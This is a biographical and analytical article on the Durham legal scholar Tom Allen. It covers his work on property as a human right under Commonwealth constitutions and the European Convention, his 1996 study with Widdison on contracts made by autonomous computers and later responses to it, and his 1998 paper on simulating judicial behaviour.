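# Tom Allen of Durham Law School: his career and his work on property, human rights and computer contracts

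## Education, legal practice and academic posts

Tom Allen is a Canadian-trained legal scholar at Durham University in north-east England. His main research area, according to his university staff profile, is property as a human right, which concerns what a government owes people when it takes or restricts what they own, and whether a court can enforce that obligation. He was already writing about property by 1993, when the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* published his article on Commonwealth constitutions and the right not to be deprived of property. Writers on artificial intelligence cite him for *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (1996), an early legal study of contracts that computers make without consulting a human. He wrote it with Robin Widdison, then director of Durham's Centre for Law and Computing.

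He signed the 1993 article "Thomas Allen", and Durham's research repository also uses that name. He is not the opera singer Sir Thomas Allen, who stepped down as the university's Chancellor in July 2022 (Durham University, *Sir Thomas Allen steps down*, 2021).

### Training and posts

Allen has a BA from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, an LLB (first degree in law) from Dalhousie Law School in Halifax, Nova Scotia, and an LLM (master's degree in law) from the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. Before becoming an academic, he practised law in Toronto and taught secondary school mathematics as a volunteer in Botswana. It is unclear which he did first. Chamberlain (2011), in *New Master Appointed for Grey College*, lists them in the same order as the staff profile, but in nearly the same words, so both are probably based on a single biographical note.

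His first academic post was at Durham, in 1991. He has also worked at Newcastle Law School and the University of Leeds, but Durham's profile gives no dates for either post, and the contents page of the 1993 journal shows no affiliation beside his name. The best evidence for the rest of the 1990s and 2000s comes from the author notes in law journals. In winter 1996 he was a Senior Lecturer in Durham's law department. The note to *The Acquisition of Property on Just Terms* (2000) lists him as Reader in Law at Durham, a rank that in British universities stood between senior lecturer and professor. By October 2010, when he published *Liberalism, Social Democracy and the Value of Property under the European Convention*, he was Professor of Law there.

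Allen became a professor between 2000 and October 2010, but the public sources consulted here do not give the exact year. His posts at Newcastle and Leeds are harder to date. Both came after 1991, since his career began at Durham, but the few known dates from his time at Durham leave several gaps when he could have held either post.

Allen was Visiting Adjunct Professor at Cornell Law School in the United States in the fall semester of 2005. That was a Cornell title and does not indicate his rank at Durham that year. He has also been a visiting lecturer at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, but his staff profile omits the date.

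Allen became Master of Grey College on 1 October 2011, succeeding Martyn Chamberlain, who had retired the day before. Durham's students belong to colleges as well as to academic departments, and the head of a college looks after its community of students and staff. The Grey Association's *Professor Tom Allen* dates his mastership from 2011 to 2022. His permanent successor, Sonia Virdee, started on 17 April 2023. When Durham University (2023) announced her appointment, it thanked Allen as an outgoing head and also thanked colleagues who had stepped up in their colleges during a transitional phase, which is consistent with a gap between his departure in 2022 and her arrival. He continued to publish on property throughout his years at Grey.

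Sources differ on Allen's present status. In April 2024 Durham's repository listed him as "Professor" on its entry for the 2000 Sydney article, which it lists as *The Power to Acquire Property on Just Terms*. By September 2024 the entry for Allen and Ulph's *Transactions at an Undervalue, Purchasers and the Human Rights Act 1998* (2004) listed him as "Emeritus Staff", the usual label for a retired academic who keeps a tie to the university. However, his staff profile still listed him as a professor in the law school in September 2025, as did a notice for his 2025 book, *Parliament, the Constitution, and Property in the United Kingdom*.

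The repository is probably more reliable. The biography on the staff profile seems old, since it lists two books, the later from 2005, and includes his appointment as Master of Grey but not the end of his term. Retired professors commonly keep the title, so a publisher can call him "Professor" without implying that he still holds a salaried chair. He most likely became emeritus between April and September 2024, though repositories can be slow to update and he may have retired earlier.

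### Taking a farm for a road

Most states give public authorities the power to take land from an owner who refuses to sell, for example when a council wants to build a road across a farm. Lawyers call this expropriation or compulsory acquisition, or eminent domain in the United States. In the introduction to a 2014 chapter on Asian constitutions, Allen treats the power as an inherent part of sovereignty, and adds that private property would mean little if governments could use the power without restraint.

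The right to property limits the state's power to take property. In this branch of law, it protects what a person already owns, although the name may suggest a right to be given property. Usually, the state may take property only if a law authorises it, the taking serves a public purpose, and the state pays the owner.

Each condition leaves room for dispute, and in *The Right to Property in Commonwealth Constitutions* (2000), Allen sorts the disputes into four questions: which interests count as property, when regulating property amounts to acquiring it, whether there are limits on the purposes for which a state may take it, and what the rules on compensation are. The question about purposes matters least in practice. According to Klug's review of the book, Allen found that courts now read "public purpose" so broadly that it hardly restricts a government, even one that takes land from one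 private person to give to another. Compensation therefore matters most, since the farmer probably can't stop the road but may still be paid the value of the land.

In the Sydney article, Allen discusses *Minister of State for the Army v Dalziel*, a wartime case in which the High Court of Australia had to decide whether the government had acquired property by occupying land without taking title to it. Dalziel ran a parking lot on land that he rented by the week. The Army took exclusive possession for an indefinite time and offered to cover his rent but not his lost profits, because the regulations ruled out payment for lost profits unless there had been an "acquisition of property". Dalziel still held the lease and his landlord still owned the land, but a majority of the judges found an acquisition because the Army now had the advantages that go with possession. One of them reasoned that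 the government could otherwise avoid paying by seizing slightly less than everything the owner had.

Chief Justice Latham dissented because he considered an open-ended right to occupy a personal interest, unlike a lease. Allen thinks the severity of the loss may have helped Dalziel. If the law had only required him to keep one space free for an officer's occasional use, the court might have found no acquisition.

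### When regulation becomes a taking

In another version of the example, the council abandons the road and leaves the farmer in possession, but bans all building on the land. The farmer keeps the title, but the land may have lost most of its market value. Does the state owe the farmer anything?

Lawyers discuss this under the heading of regulatory takings. The classic statement comes from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the United States Supreme Court, in *Pennsylvania Coal v Mahon* (1922): government may regulate property up to a point, but "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking". One factor Holmes considered was how much value the owner had lost. Without such a rule, a state could make property useless to its owner and pay nothing, so long as it left the owner with legal title. But nearly every planning rule, safety standard or rent control lowers the value of somebody's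 property, and ordinary government would become very expensive if each one triggered a duty to pay. Holmes's formula does not define where "too far" begins.

It also matters whether a court looks at what the owner lost or at what the state gained. The Australian constitution uses the phrase "acquisition" of property, which points towards the gain. In the *Tasmanian Dams* case (1983), federal legislation barred development on certain land in Tasmania unless the federal government consented. Most High Court judges held that a power of veto was not an interest in the land, so the government had acquired no property. Justice Deane disagreed. He thought a total ban could count as an acquisition if it gave the government or someone else an "identifiable and measurable advantage", but a rule that merely adjusted competing interests, or had only a slight effect, would not. In 2000, Allen thought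 the court had since moved towards Deane's view, especially in cases where the government cancelled its own debts, which gave it no new property but plainly left it better off.

If a building ban wipes out most of the land's value, the farmer has a strong claim under a test based only on loss. But if the test is based on what the state acquired, the farmer has to show that someone on the other side gained something.

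### Parliament, Strasbourg and the British courts

All this depends on a court being able to overrule the legislature. No court in the United Kingdom can strike down an Act of Parliament, because under the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty Parliament may pass any law it likes, including one that takes the farm without compensation.

On Allen's account, as Klug summarises it, the common law still gave the farmer some protection through two settled principles. Only Parliament could authorise a compulsory taking, and it should do so only in the public interest and with compensation. Judges applied the second principle when interpreting statutes. If the Act authorising the road did not mention payment, they presumed that Parliament meant the farmer to be paid, but they could not presume this if the Act clearly ruled payment out. The farmer therefore had something close to a right to compensation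 in ordinary cases, but could not enforce it where Parliament had deliberately decided against paying.

Many countries that inherited English law closed that gap by putting the rule into a written constitution. *The development of written rights to property* (Allen, 2000) traces how they did it. Some clauses follow the United States Bill of Rights, many follow early Indian legislation, and some more recent ones borrow from the European Convention on Human Rights. Canada and Australia have no right to property in their federal constitutions. In Australia the result is much the same, however, because the federal parliament has power to acquire property only on "just terms".

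In Britain the main change came from the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among European states. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints under it. The original text had no right to property, but a protocol that came into force in 1954 added one. Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 entitles every "natural or legal person", meaning companies as well as people, to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions. It forbids depriving people of their possessions, as with the road across the farm, except in the public interest and under conditions laid down by law. States may still control, in the general interest, how people use property, as with the building ban.

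The article doesn't mention compensation. Allen (2006) points out in *Compensation for Property under the European Convention on Human Rights* that the right to compensation is implied, and that the Strasbourg judges developed it themselves. They did so through the idea of a "fair balance". In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v Sweden* (1982), the court held that any interference with possessions must strike a fair balance between the needs of the community and the rights of the individual. In two British cases of 1986, *James* and *Lithgow*, it held that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value would normally upset that balance. The word "normally" leaves a government some room, so the farmer has a strong claim to payment but no guarantee of the full market price in every case.

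The building ban is a weaker case under the same article. In Britain, farmland is worth far less than land with permission for houses, but Allen observes in his 2010 paper that nobody suggests refusing permission breaches the Convention simply because it denies the owner a more profitable use.

Before the Human Rights Act 1998 took effect in 2000, a British farmer who wanted to rely directly on the European Convention on Human Rights had to take the complaint to Strasbourg. The Act allowed people to make the argument in British courts. According to the abstract of Allen's 2005 book, *Property and the Human Rights Act 1998*, judges have had to consider the effect of the Convention's First Protocol on fields as varied as insolvency, taxation, planning, and landlord and tenant law. The Act can also work against owners, since other Convention rights may conflict with theirs. For instance, a tenant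 facing eviction can invoke the right to respect for the home.

The Act left parliamentary sovereignty formally intact. A court must read legislation in line with the Convention as far as it can. If it cannot, a higher court may declare the legislation incompatible, but the legislation stays in force. A farmer whose land was taken under a statute that expressly refused compensation could win such a declaration and still be paid nothing, unless Parliament changed the law or the Strasbourg court later awarded compensation. Protection therefore depends a good deal on politicians' restraint. Allen's 2025 book is about whether Parliament itself recognises a constitutional right to property.

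## The computing papers of 1996 to 1999

While publishing his first property articles, Allen also wrote about computers with Widdison, who tended to make long-range forecasts. In *Beyond Woolf*, Widdison (1997) predicted that within twenty-five years courts would normally hear expert witnesses by video, and he saw no decisive reason why jurors had to sit in the same room. The publication list on Allen's staff profile omits the computing papers, but it has no dated item before 2000, so the omission doesn't show what he thinks of them now.

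### A sale the seller never hears about

Before the mid-1990s, most trading by computer was between businesses that already knew each other. They first signed an "interchange agreement" to settle the legal framework, then used computers for repeat orders. Allen and Widdison expected the Internet to bring one-off deals between strangers, arranged by autonomous computers, which they defined as machines that learn from experience, change their own instructions and decide on a trade without human approval.

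In their example, a buyer who has never dealt with a widget merchant contacts the merchant's computer and asks the price. The computer checks the stock, calculates a price with a complex formula that it has evolved for itself, and quotes it. When the buyer places an order, the computer accepts, has the widgets sent out and debits the buyer's bank account. The merchant never learns of the sale. They ask whether there is a contract and, if so, between whom.

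Allen and Widdison analysed the sale under a mixture of English and American law. A contract needs at least two parties, an agreement between them, an intention to create legal relations, and consideration, which means that each side gives or promises something of value in exchange. The buyer and the merchant can be parties, but the computer can't, because neither legal system treats it as a legal person, an entity that can hold rights and duties and make contracts.

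Agreement is harder to establish. Courts usually look for an offer and an acceptance. Making a computer available to customers is probably no more an offer than a shop window display is, and quoting a price in answer to a question normally just gives information. So the offer is probably the buyer's order, and the acceptance has to be the computer's reply. But an acceptance must show a party's intention to accept, and the computer was not a party, while the merchant did not know about the sale. It is also hard to say that the program embodied the merchant's intention, because the computer reached the decision by itself, using a formula that the merchant had never seen.

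The intention to create legal relations raises the same difficulty. Courts presume that people in business intend their deals to be binding, and a court could apply that presumption to the widget sale. If it refused, it would have to find somebody's intention. Consideration is a problem only until the widgets have arrived and the buyer has paid, when each side has plainly given something. Before then, the buyer has only the computer's "promise" to supply.

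### Making the computer a legal person

One solution would be to treat the computer as a legal person. The law already does this for companies and, in a limited form, for ships, and Allen and Widdison found no principle that ruled it out for computers. They then considered whether moral entitlement, social reality or convenience gave a positive reason to do it.

They quickly dismissed the argument from moral entitlement. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum had argued in 1992 that a self-conscious artificial intelligence would deserve legal personality. Allen and Widdison were not convinced that computers could become self-conscious, or that self-consciousness was the right test. In any case, the people trading through the computer need protection in the widget sale, and the computer doesn't because it has no stake in the sale.

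Allen and Widdison were more interested in social reality. Outsiders came to deal with a business as a single body, its members began to think of it that way too, and lawmakers eventually found it simpler to hold the company to the contract than to pursue its members. Allen and Widdison took this account from the legal theorist Gunther Teubner and adapted it to machines. In their version, a computer has the social capacity to make agreements once the people dealing with it regard the computer, and not its controllers, as the source of its messages. People don't think of a vending machine this way, because they know its owner sets the price, but they do say that a chess computer plays chess.

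They proposed to look for a trading strategy as evidence. An adult would probably conclude that a child understands bargaining once the child starts to haggle sensibly, and even in 1996 they thought it conceivable that a computer could do the same. This test avoids any argument about whether the machine "understands" what it is doing. They also suggested that lawyers might find it easier to recognise a "partnership" between a human and a computer, whose joint behaviour does not belong wholly to either.

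The law gives ships a form of personality for convenience. It lets people with an interest in a ship's business have the ship arrested, which is useful and fairly cheap. With computers, Allen and Widdison thought the cost would probably outweigh the benefit. Somebody would first have to decide whether the legal person was the hardware or the software, and what would happen if different people maintained parts of it on several sites.

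Companies have a similar problem, since their members and managers change, and a public register solves it. A computer register could work in the same way, with each trader recording a name and signature for the machine and accepting responsibility for it. But incorporation also brings limited liability and an entity that survives changes of membership, which help to justify the expense. A computer register would secure only enforceable contracts. Allen and Widdison argued that traders prepared to go to that trouble could get the same result for less by signing an interchange or network agreement. This answer is slightly odd in an article about traders who have signed nothing with each other, although an agreement covering everyone on a network might solve the problem.

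### Leaving it a machine

If the law still treats the computer as a machine, courts could enforce its sales without looking for a human decision behind each one. The merchant presumably has a general intention to honour whatever sales the computer makes, and a court could accept that as enough. Courts already hold people to contracts they signed without reading, because others reasonably rely on the signature, and making a trading computer available invites similar reliance. The presumption about business deals would also help, but courts would have to extend it to consumer sales, perhaps with an exception to stop sellers from using it against consumers.

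Allen and Widdison worried about how far this stretches the comparison. People who sign an unread contract at least know that they are making a contract, but the widget merchant does not. Allen and Widdison also expected computers to handle a large share of future sales, so an exception made for computers might eventually overshadow the rule, and contract law might no longer require a meeting of human minds. They said lawyers should decide whether they want this before it happens, but did not say that it would be wrong.

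Alternatively, courts could pretend that every message from the computer comes directly from its controller, as if the computer were a telephone or a fax machine. An American appeal court had done something close to this in *State Farm v Bockhorst* (1972). A motorist let his car insurance lapse, killed a pedestrian, and then sent the insurer a cheque and asked it to restore the policy retroactively. The insurer's agent warned the company about the accident, but the data entry clerks had no way to record it, and the computer sent a notice of reinstatement. The court held the insurer to the notice and attributed the mistake to the people running the computer. Treating the machine as a mere tool leaves contract doctrine unchanged and gives controllers a good reason to program and supervise their computers carefully.

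But Allen and Widdison thought the tool fiction unnecessarily harsh. A computer may be able to send a huge range of messages, including some its controller would consider very unlikely, and under the fiction the controller is bound by all of them. Sometimes the other party can avoid the loss more cheaply. If a vending machine drops two drinks for the price of one, the customer can't claim that the owner has decided to halve the price. Any of these approaches could produce unwanted bargains, but under a looser rule on intention, courts could make exceptions based on what traders reasonably expect. If the computer were a legal person, they could apply the limits that agency law places on an agent's authority. The tool fiction leaves no room for such adjustments because it treats the computer as never acting on its own.

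Finally, courts could keep the existing doctrine and refuse to enforce agreements that don't satisfy it. Many computer sales would still be enforceable. An e-mail carries a human's message, and a program with a fixed instruction to accept any offer above a certain price carries out its owner's decision. A trader could also promise in advance to honour every order placed with the computer. But Allen and Widdison concluded that existing doctrine would deny validity to agreements generated by an autonomous computer, since it is hard to describe the output of a program that keeps changing itself as an expression of anyone's intention. They don't really explain why the advance promise, which a human makes before any trading starts, could not cover these sales too.

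They objected that refusal would make the law lose touch with commerce. The validity of the widget sale would depend on whether the computer was autonomous, though the buyer might be unable to tell and the parties might not care. Even a merchant who was delighted with the price would have no enforceable contract.

### What they predicted

Allen and Widdison wanted the law to uphold these agreements. They argued that traders would go on using computers whatever the courts did, and that an enforceable agreement is worth more because its holder can sell it on. They also argued that, in fairness, a merchant who uses a computer to benefit from other people's promises should accept the burden of the agreements the computer makes.

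They concluded that courts would most likely relax the requirement that the parties' intention relate to the offer and acceptance of the specific agreement. In the short term, this would achieve the result with the least damage to existing doctrine. In the longer term, pressure might grow to treat computers, and partnerships of computers and people, as legal persons, at least for deciding when a contract has been formed. They added that as traders gave computers more autonomy, legal personality would at some point become appropriate, because traders would already have given computers that role.

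Allen and Widdison foresaw a legal personality for computers that concerned forming contracts, not rights for machines, and they were not calling for it to be granted in 1996. They based the forecast on their argument from social reality, which doesn't address the cost of a register. Registration would have to become cheaper or more useful in the meantime, and they don't say how.

### Later answers

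Ian Kerr of the University of Western Ontario took up the problem three years later in the law journal of Dalhousie, where Allen had taken his LLB. Kerr's *Spirits in a Material World* (1999) used Allen and Widdison's three grounds for personality and quoted them on both sides of the question. Kerr gave their chess comparison as part of the case for personality, and replied that being able to think of a computer as a person is no reason to make it one. He answered Curtis Karnow's proposal for a registry of certified software agents by quoting their objection that registration was superfluous. Both uses are fair, since Allen and Widdison thought that social practice might one day justify personality and that a register would probably cost too much for what it achieved.

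Kerr also considered whether courts could uphold these contracts under the usual objective test. Under that test, courts ask what a reasonable person would take someone's conduct to mean, not what that person intended. He thought this failed where a machine made an offer that its user neither knew of nor predicted, because the user had done nothing that looked like assent to those terms. Allen and Widdison's comparison with unread contracts suggests the reply that putting the machine online was the relevant conduct.

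Kerr's own solution was to borrow from agency law, the rules on people who act for others, without making the computer a legal person. Roman slaves made contracts for their masters although they were not legal persons, and in modern law a child may act as an agent in a contract that he or she could not personally make. A user would be bound by what the device did within the authority she had given it, or appeared to have given it, and could choose to adopt a deal that went further. Allen and Widdison had mentioned agency as something that came with personality, and Kerr separated the two. His approach removes the need for a register and softens the tool fiction, which most of the electronic commerce laws then in draft came close to adopting. But it is hard to say how much authority a machine has when it learns for itself how to do its job. Kerr asks whether a device told to buy shares may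 open a line of credit to pay for them, and what happens if it picks an illegitimate lender.

Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, reached a similar position with modern trading algorithms in mind. In a footnote, she quotes Allen and Widdison's finding that an autonomous computer's agreements would be invalid under existing doctrine. Her argument also counts against the route they thought most likely. She argues that a general intention to agree to some terms is not enough, and that a company that cannot predict what its algorithm will agree to has not shown an intention to be bound by any particular terms.

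Scholz would treat such algorithms as "constructive agents", again without personality, and expects companies to authorise them mainly by ratification, adopting a deal after the algorithm has made it. A company might show the necessary intent by monitoring the algorithm in real time, by insuring against its unexpected actions, or by having a human approve each transaction. Human approval would sacrifice much of the benefit that Allen and Widdison wanted to preserve, since they had warned that the advantages of automation would disappear if traders had to authorise or ratify every sale. Insurance is less of a burden, but it seems weak evidence that a company meant to be bound by a particular bargain. Ratification also requires knowledge of the deal, so it could not help with the widget sale, where the merchant never finds out. That sale would depend entirely on the authority given beforehand.

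In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model laws for states to enact if they wish, addressed part of the problem by adopting a Model Law on Automated Contracting. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a General Assembly resolution of 4 December 2024. Under article 5(1), a contract formed by an automated system cannot be denied validity or enforceability solely because no natural person reviewed or intervened in its formation. In a state that enacts the article, this removes the main ground on which Allen and Widdison expected courts to refuse enforcement, though a contract may still fail for other reasons. A UNCITRAL working paper describes the difficulty much as they did, as one of tracing an AI system's output to the will of a particular party. Legal personality is still under discussion in England and Wales, where the Law Commission, which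 advises on law reform, gave it a section in *AI and the Law* (2025). The Commission's view is close to the one Allen and Widdison reached in 1996. It made no proposals and thought AI systems not yet complex enough to warrant the status, according to MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025). It called personality a "perhaps radical" option that might become more relevant as the systems advance, as reported in Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

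### Simulating judges

Allen and Widdison also worked with Michael Aikenhead, a colleague at Durham's Centre for Law and Computing. In *Computer Simulation of Judicial Behaviour*, Allen, Aikenhead and Widdison (1998) asked whether simulation could show what makes judges consistent when they decide the same point of law. The Nuffield Foundation funded the work. All three gave the Centre as their address, which places Allen at Durham that year.

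In principle, higher courts settle disagreements among lower ones, but few disputes get that far. Nobody can rearrange the courts to test which structure works best, but a simulation might let researchers try out the alternatives.

Their practical example came from local government. Education authorities in England and Wales decided which pupils should receive a statement of special educational needs, and in 1992 the Audit Commission reported that the proportion of pupils with statements was about 100 times higher in some authorities than in others. Differences in wealth between districts could not explain this. The Commission blamed the statute's vague definition, which authorities interpreted differently. Parents could appeal to the Secretary of State, but the government did not normally publish the appeal decisions, so other authorities could learn little from them. Allen and his colleagues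 thought a model might help in choosing between remedies such as publishing those decisions, moving all decisions to one body, or penalising authorities that issued too many statements.

Allen and his colleagues surveyed existing models of precedent for ideas rather than building their own. William Landes and Richard Posner had treated precedent as a stock of capital that loses value as it ages. This helps to explain why litigants may produce too little precedent, but not why judges follow it. Eric Rasmusen had tried to explain why judges do so using game theory. In his model, a judge loses influence by following earlier judges and gains it when later judges follow him. A stable system can emerge if judges follow only those predecessors who respected precedent themselves. Allen and his colleagues found the model's practical lessons weak, since one amounted to appointing judges who already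 like following precedent. Rasmusen also had to assume what judges expect of each other, and Allen and his colleagues thought the origin of those expectations was among the most interesting questions.

Models from outside law seemed more promising. Andrzej Nowak and Bibb Latané had placed simulated people on a grid, where each person's opinion changed depending on how persuasive the others were, how close they were and how many of them agreed. In a model of judges, prestige could replace persuasiveness, and position in the court hierarchy could replace distance. A researcher could then change the rules and see whether dissenting judges conformed.

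Allen and his colleagues recognised a serious objection to this kind of modelling. A program needs a limited set of actors and variables, and a precedent may not have one. It depends on litigants finding the money for a trial, lawyers advising that a trial is worthwhile, and a reporter thinking the judgment worth publishing. Some theorists also argue that nobody knows what principle a case stands for until a later court uses it. Supporters of modelling usually reply that some of the factors can be identified, but Allen and his colleagues pointed out that this does not make the results useful. If legal decisions resemble the weather, a model might be accurate only over a period too short to matter. They said they were not ready to answer the objection fully, but they thought critics exaggerated the practical problem of uncertainty. They also doubted that a higher court's ruling or a new statute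 always cures inconsistency as well as lawyers suppose.

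## Property in Commonwealth constitutions and European human rights law, to 2011

Allen wrote about property before he wrote about computing. His article on Commonwealth constitutions appeared in 1993, three years before *Can Computers Make Contracts?* He returned to constitutional property rights in his first book, *The Right to Property in Commonwealth Constitutions*, which Cambridge University Press published in March 2000. A library catalogue record for the book dates from February 1999, so he was probably writing it while the last of the computing papers were coming out.

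### An unwritten right and its written versions

England has no constitutional right to property in the strict sense, because its courts cannot strike down laws that violate such a right. But in *The right to property at common law*, the book's second chapter, Allen (2000) argues that English lawyers long recognised a fundamental right in an older sense. Most English writers from the Middle Ages to the seventeenth century believed that fundamental law limited the state's power. Under parliamentary sovereignty, the right survived as an ethical limit on Parliament and in the judges' presumption of compensation, which Parliament could override.

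Most Commonwealth states later put the rule into written constitutions. Allen traces the early drafting from the Government of Ireland Act 1920. Nigeria's bill of rights became a model for other former colonies. He notes that British drafters were uneasy about letting judges review legislation. Countries that wrote their own constitutions, most recently South Africa, were more willing to give courts that power.

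Until the late 1970s, most Commonwealth courts read constitutions legalistically. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from many Commonwealth countries, at first treated a constitution much like an ordinary statute, but later came to see constitutions as special documents that called for a generous reading. According to Klug, Allen found that the change made very little difference to property, because judges still interpreted the right to property in light of values that earlier judges had developed.

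### Answers to the four questions

Allen distinguished the popular idea of property from the lawyer's, and what private law treats as property from what a constitution protects. A constitution could protect communal land or welfare benefits, for example, even if private law did not treat them as anybody's property. But Allen concluded that most judges regard constitutional property as essentially private property, an area of personal autonomy that consists of rights more than obligations. He expected this view to prevail even in South Africa, where the constitution was partly meant to undo the distribution of land under apartheid.

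Constitutional protection against regulation depends a lot on the wording of the property clause. Hepburn (2020), in *Remedying Misaligned Norms in International and Constitutional Law*, cites Allen's Sydney article when explaining why regulatory takings claims rarely succeed under Australia's "acquisition" clause. In *ICM Agriculture* (2009), farmers lost about 70% of their water entitlements when a new scheme replaced their licences, but the High Court found no acquisition because the state had gained no larger right to the water. In 2012, tobacco companies challenged a law that kept their trade marks off cigarette packets. Chief Justice French accepted that this might be a "taking", but found no acquisition because the government had received no proprietary benefit. That seems stricter than Justice Deane's test of a measurable advantage, which Allen thought in 2000 the court was moving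 towards. Investment treaty tribunals usually ask what the investor lost, so Hepburn argues that foreign investors in Australia are better protected than local ones. Hepburn also cites Allen's 2000 book for the history of constitutional property rights in the common law world.

Allen compared two cases on the purposes for which a government may take property: an early Indian case, *Bihar v Singh* (1952), and an American one, *Hawaii Housing Authority v Midkiff* (1984). In the Indian case, the court tried to apply the idea that a government may take property only for public needs such as roads and hospitals. In the American case, the Supreme Court allowed Hawaii to transfer land from large landlords to their tenants. Allen thought the broader view of permitted purposes had won, and that elected majorities had not threatened economic and political stability as the American framers had feared.

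Allen concluded that the guarantee of compensation fully protects the individual. This is too strong if compensation means the market price, since people often value a home at more than a buyer would pay. He seems to have become less sure, because he suggests in a footnote to his 2010 article that, on the liberal view, compensation should arguably cover this personal value too.

### Klug's review

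Heinz Klug, of the University of Wisconsin Law School, admired the book's range and Allen's ability to find common issues in very different legal systems. Klug also thought the comparison would help American readers, whose law on takings he called notoriously indeterminate. But he had serious reservations about how Allen dealt with colonial history.

Allen had seen that constitutions drafted under British influence differed from those that countries made for themselves, but on Klug's reading he attributed the difference to changing fashions among drafters. Klug thought he should have considered settler and colonial interests, which had reason to want a property clause because it could protect those who already held land from the majority that was about to gain the vote.

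Klug also objected to the central place the book gives the common law. If judges interpret a former colony's constitution through common law values, they may treat the rules of the colonial period as a timeless system of civilised rights. That view leaves out the enclosure of common land in England and the common law's refusal to recognise the property of indigenous peoples. The objection is partly to the judges, since Allen was describing how they think, which doesn't mean he agreed with them. But Klug has a point about the book's structure, because a history that begins with a right in English law and follows its spread makes dispossession look like a side issue.

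Allen discussed communal property and how colonial officials used John Locke's theory that labour creates ownership to classify indigenous rights as rights of use only. But Klug was disappointed that he said so little about *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), in which the High Court of Australia recognised native title to land. Some of the judges had linked the denial of indigenous property to the coherence of modern claims to property, and Klug thought this raised doubts about the legitimacy of property rights across former colonies. He also noted that Allen largely confined his discussion of redistribution to the chapter on public purpose and gave India less weight because it had removed the right to property from its constitution. Allen later wrote about India, land redistribution, colonial land settlement in Sudan and the rights of the Sami.

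### From the Commonwealth to Strasbourg

From 2003 Allen asked similar questions about the European Convention on Human Rights. *The Autonomous Meaning of 'Possessions' under the European Convention on Human Rights* (2003) deals with what the right to property covers. The Strasbourg court defines "possessions" independently of national law, so a government can't avoid review merely because its own law does not classify something as property. Allen turned to regulation in *Human Rights and Regulatory Takings* (2005), published in the *Journal of Environmental Law*.

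His second book, *Property and the Human Rights Act 1998*, also came out in 2005. In it he set out to organise the large case law of the Strasbourg and British courts and to suggest where it was heading. The book starts with the history of the right to property and then covers the tests that courts apply to any claim, such as whether the interference was lawful and whether it struck a fair balance. Later chapters cover particular subjects, including compensation, land use, private law and confiscation, and the book ends with the purpose of Article 1 of Protocol No. 1. The *Cambridge Law Journal* reviewed it in 2006.

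Allen pursued the question of purpose in his article on compensation, which he circulated as a working paper in November 2006. The *Michigan Journal of International Law* published it in volume 28, according to its contents page, although Durham's list gives volume 27. Allen argues that the Strasbourg court has wavered between two theories. Under the "integrated" theory, the right to property serves the same values as the other Convention rights and judges should interpret it in the same way, which he thinks would support a social model of property. Under the "comparative" theory, judges look outside the Convention to how legal systems generally protect property, which leads to a legal or an economic model. Allen finds that the judges usually talk as if they held the integrated theory but more often decide cases by the comparative one. He tests this on compensation because Article 1 does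 not mention it, so the rules the judges developed reveal what they think the right protects.

In *James*, one of the British cases of 1986, the European Court of Human Rights observed that the legal systems of the Convention states allowed uncompensated takings only in exceptional circumstances. Allen objects that the judges did not explain why this was relevant, or whether they meant a general practice or a principle that courts could enforce. The difference matters in Britain, where Parliament may routinely compensate owners without giving any court the power to make it do so.

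Xu quotes the Michigan article in *A law and community approach to compensation for takings of property*. The quotation concerns the limits written into Article 1, which Allen understood as a way to reduce Article 1's effect on state power. Xu had co-edited a 2016 collection with a chapter by Allen, so the citation is not evidence that the Michigan article was widely read. Neither Xu's article nor Hepburn's shows a court adopting Allen's reasoning.

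### Why the drafters left out compensation

In *Liberalism, Social Democracy and the Value of Property under the European Convention* (2010), Allen asks how judges came to find a right to compensation in a text that omits it. He begins with two views of property that had strong support in post-war Europe.

Liberals hold that owners are naturally free to use and sell what they own, and that the state must justify any interference. In their view, a free market shows what property is really worth, so expropriation is fair only if it leaves the owner no worse off than a voluntary sale would. Justice Antonin Scalia of the United States Supreme Court added an argument from democracy in 1988. A legislature that wants to help tenants can cap their rents, which keeps the cost off the public budget, or raise taxes to fund grants. Scalia argued that voters are more likely to notice what the policy costs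 if the state must fully compensate landlords.

Social democrats saw a failure to regulate as the greater danger, because uncontrolled markets had left people without basic necessities before the war. They regarded compensation as economic policy, comparable to unemployment support, and wanted legislatures to set it. They also doubted that market prices were a fair measure. If planners might allow building somewhere in an area, buyers bid up plots all over it, though only some will get permission. Economists had observed that the plots' combined rise in value often exceeded the value of the development itself. Britain's Town and Country Planning Act 1947 therefore based compensation on the existing use of land, until Parliament moved back towards market values in 1959.

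European governments negotiated Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 while the 1947 rules were in force. They rejected a draft that prohibited "arbitrary confiscation", because some thought it would oblige them to pay for nationalised property. They also rejected three versions that referred to compensation. Allen concludes that they accepted their disagreement about compensation and deliberately left it out.

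The Strasbourg court at first read the text in a way that suited social democrats. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), which concerned the confiscation of obscene material, it called states the "sole judges" of whether such a control on property was necessary. Six years later, in *Sporrong and Lönnroth*, it introduced the fair balance test without mentioning *Handyside*. The owners in *Sporrong* could still live in, let or sell their buildings, but permits allowing the city to expropriate the buildings had lowered their market price for years. The court thought Sweden could have kept the balance fair by compensating the owners for the delay.

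Allen argues that the judges ignored the reason for the permits. The authorities issued them early to freeze the level of compensation, so that owners could not later claim the value that public redevelopment had added to their land. He also notes that the court did not claim that European opinion had changed since the 1950s. In *James* and *Lithgow* it said that the right would be largely "illusory and ineffective" if states could normally take property without compensation. Allen considers this circular, since it is true only if the purpose of the right is the liberal one.

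His history is persuasive about what the governments wanted, but it doesn't determine how judges should read the text today. He accepts that the court does not feel bound by the drafters' expectations, and an agreement to disagree could be a reason for judges to settle the question later. His complaint that they settled it without giving reasons is harder to answer.

### When the state may pay less

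*James* and *Lithgow* still left room for the social democratic view, because the court said that economic reform or social justice might justify paying less than full market value. In *James*, a British law let tenants with long leases buy out their landlords at a price that could exclude the building. The government argued that the typical tenant had already paid for the building through decades of maintenance, and the court accepted this.

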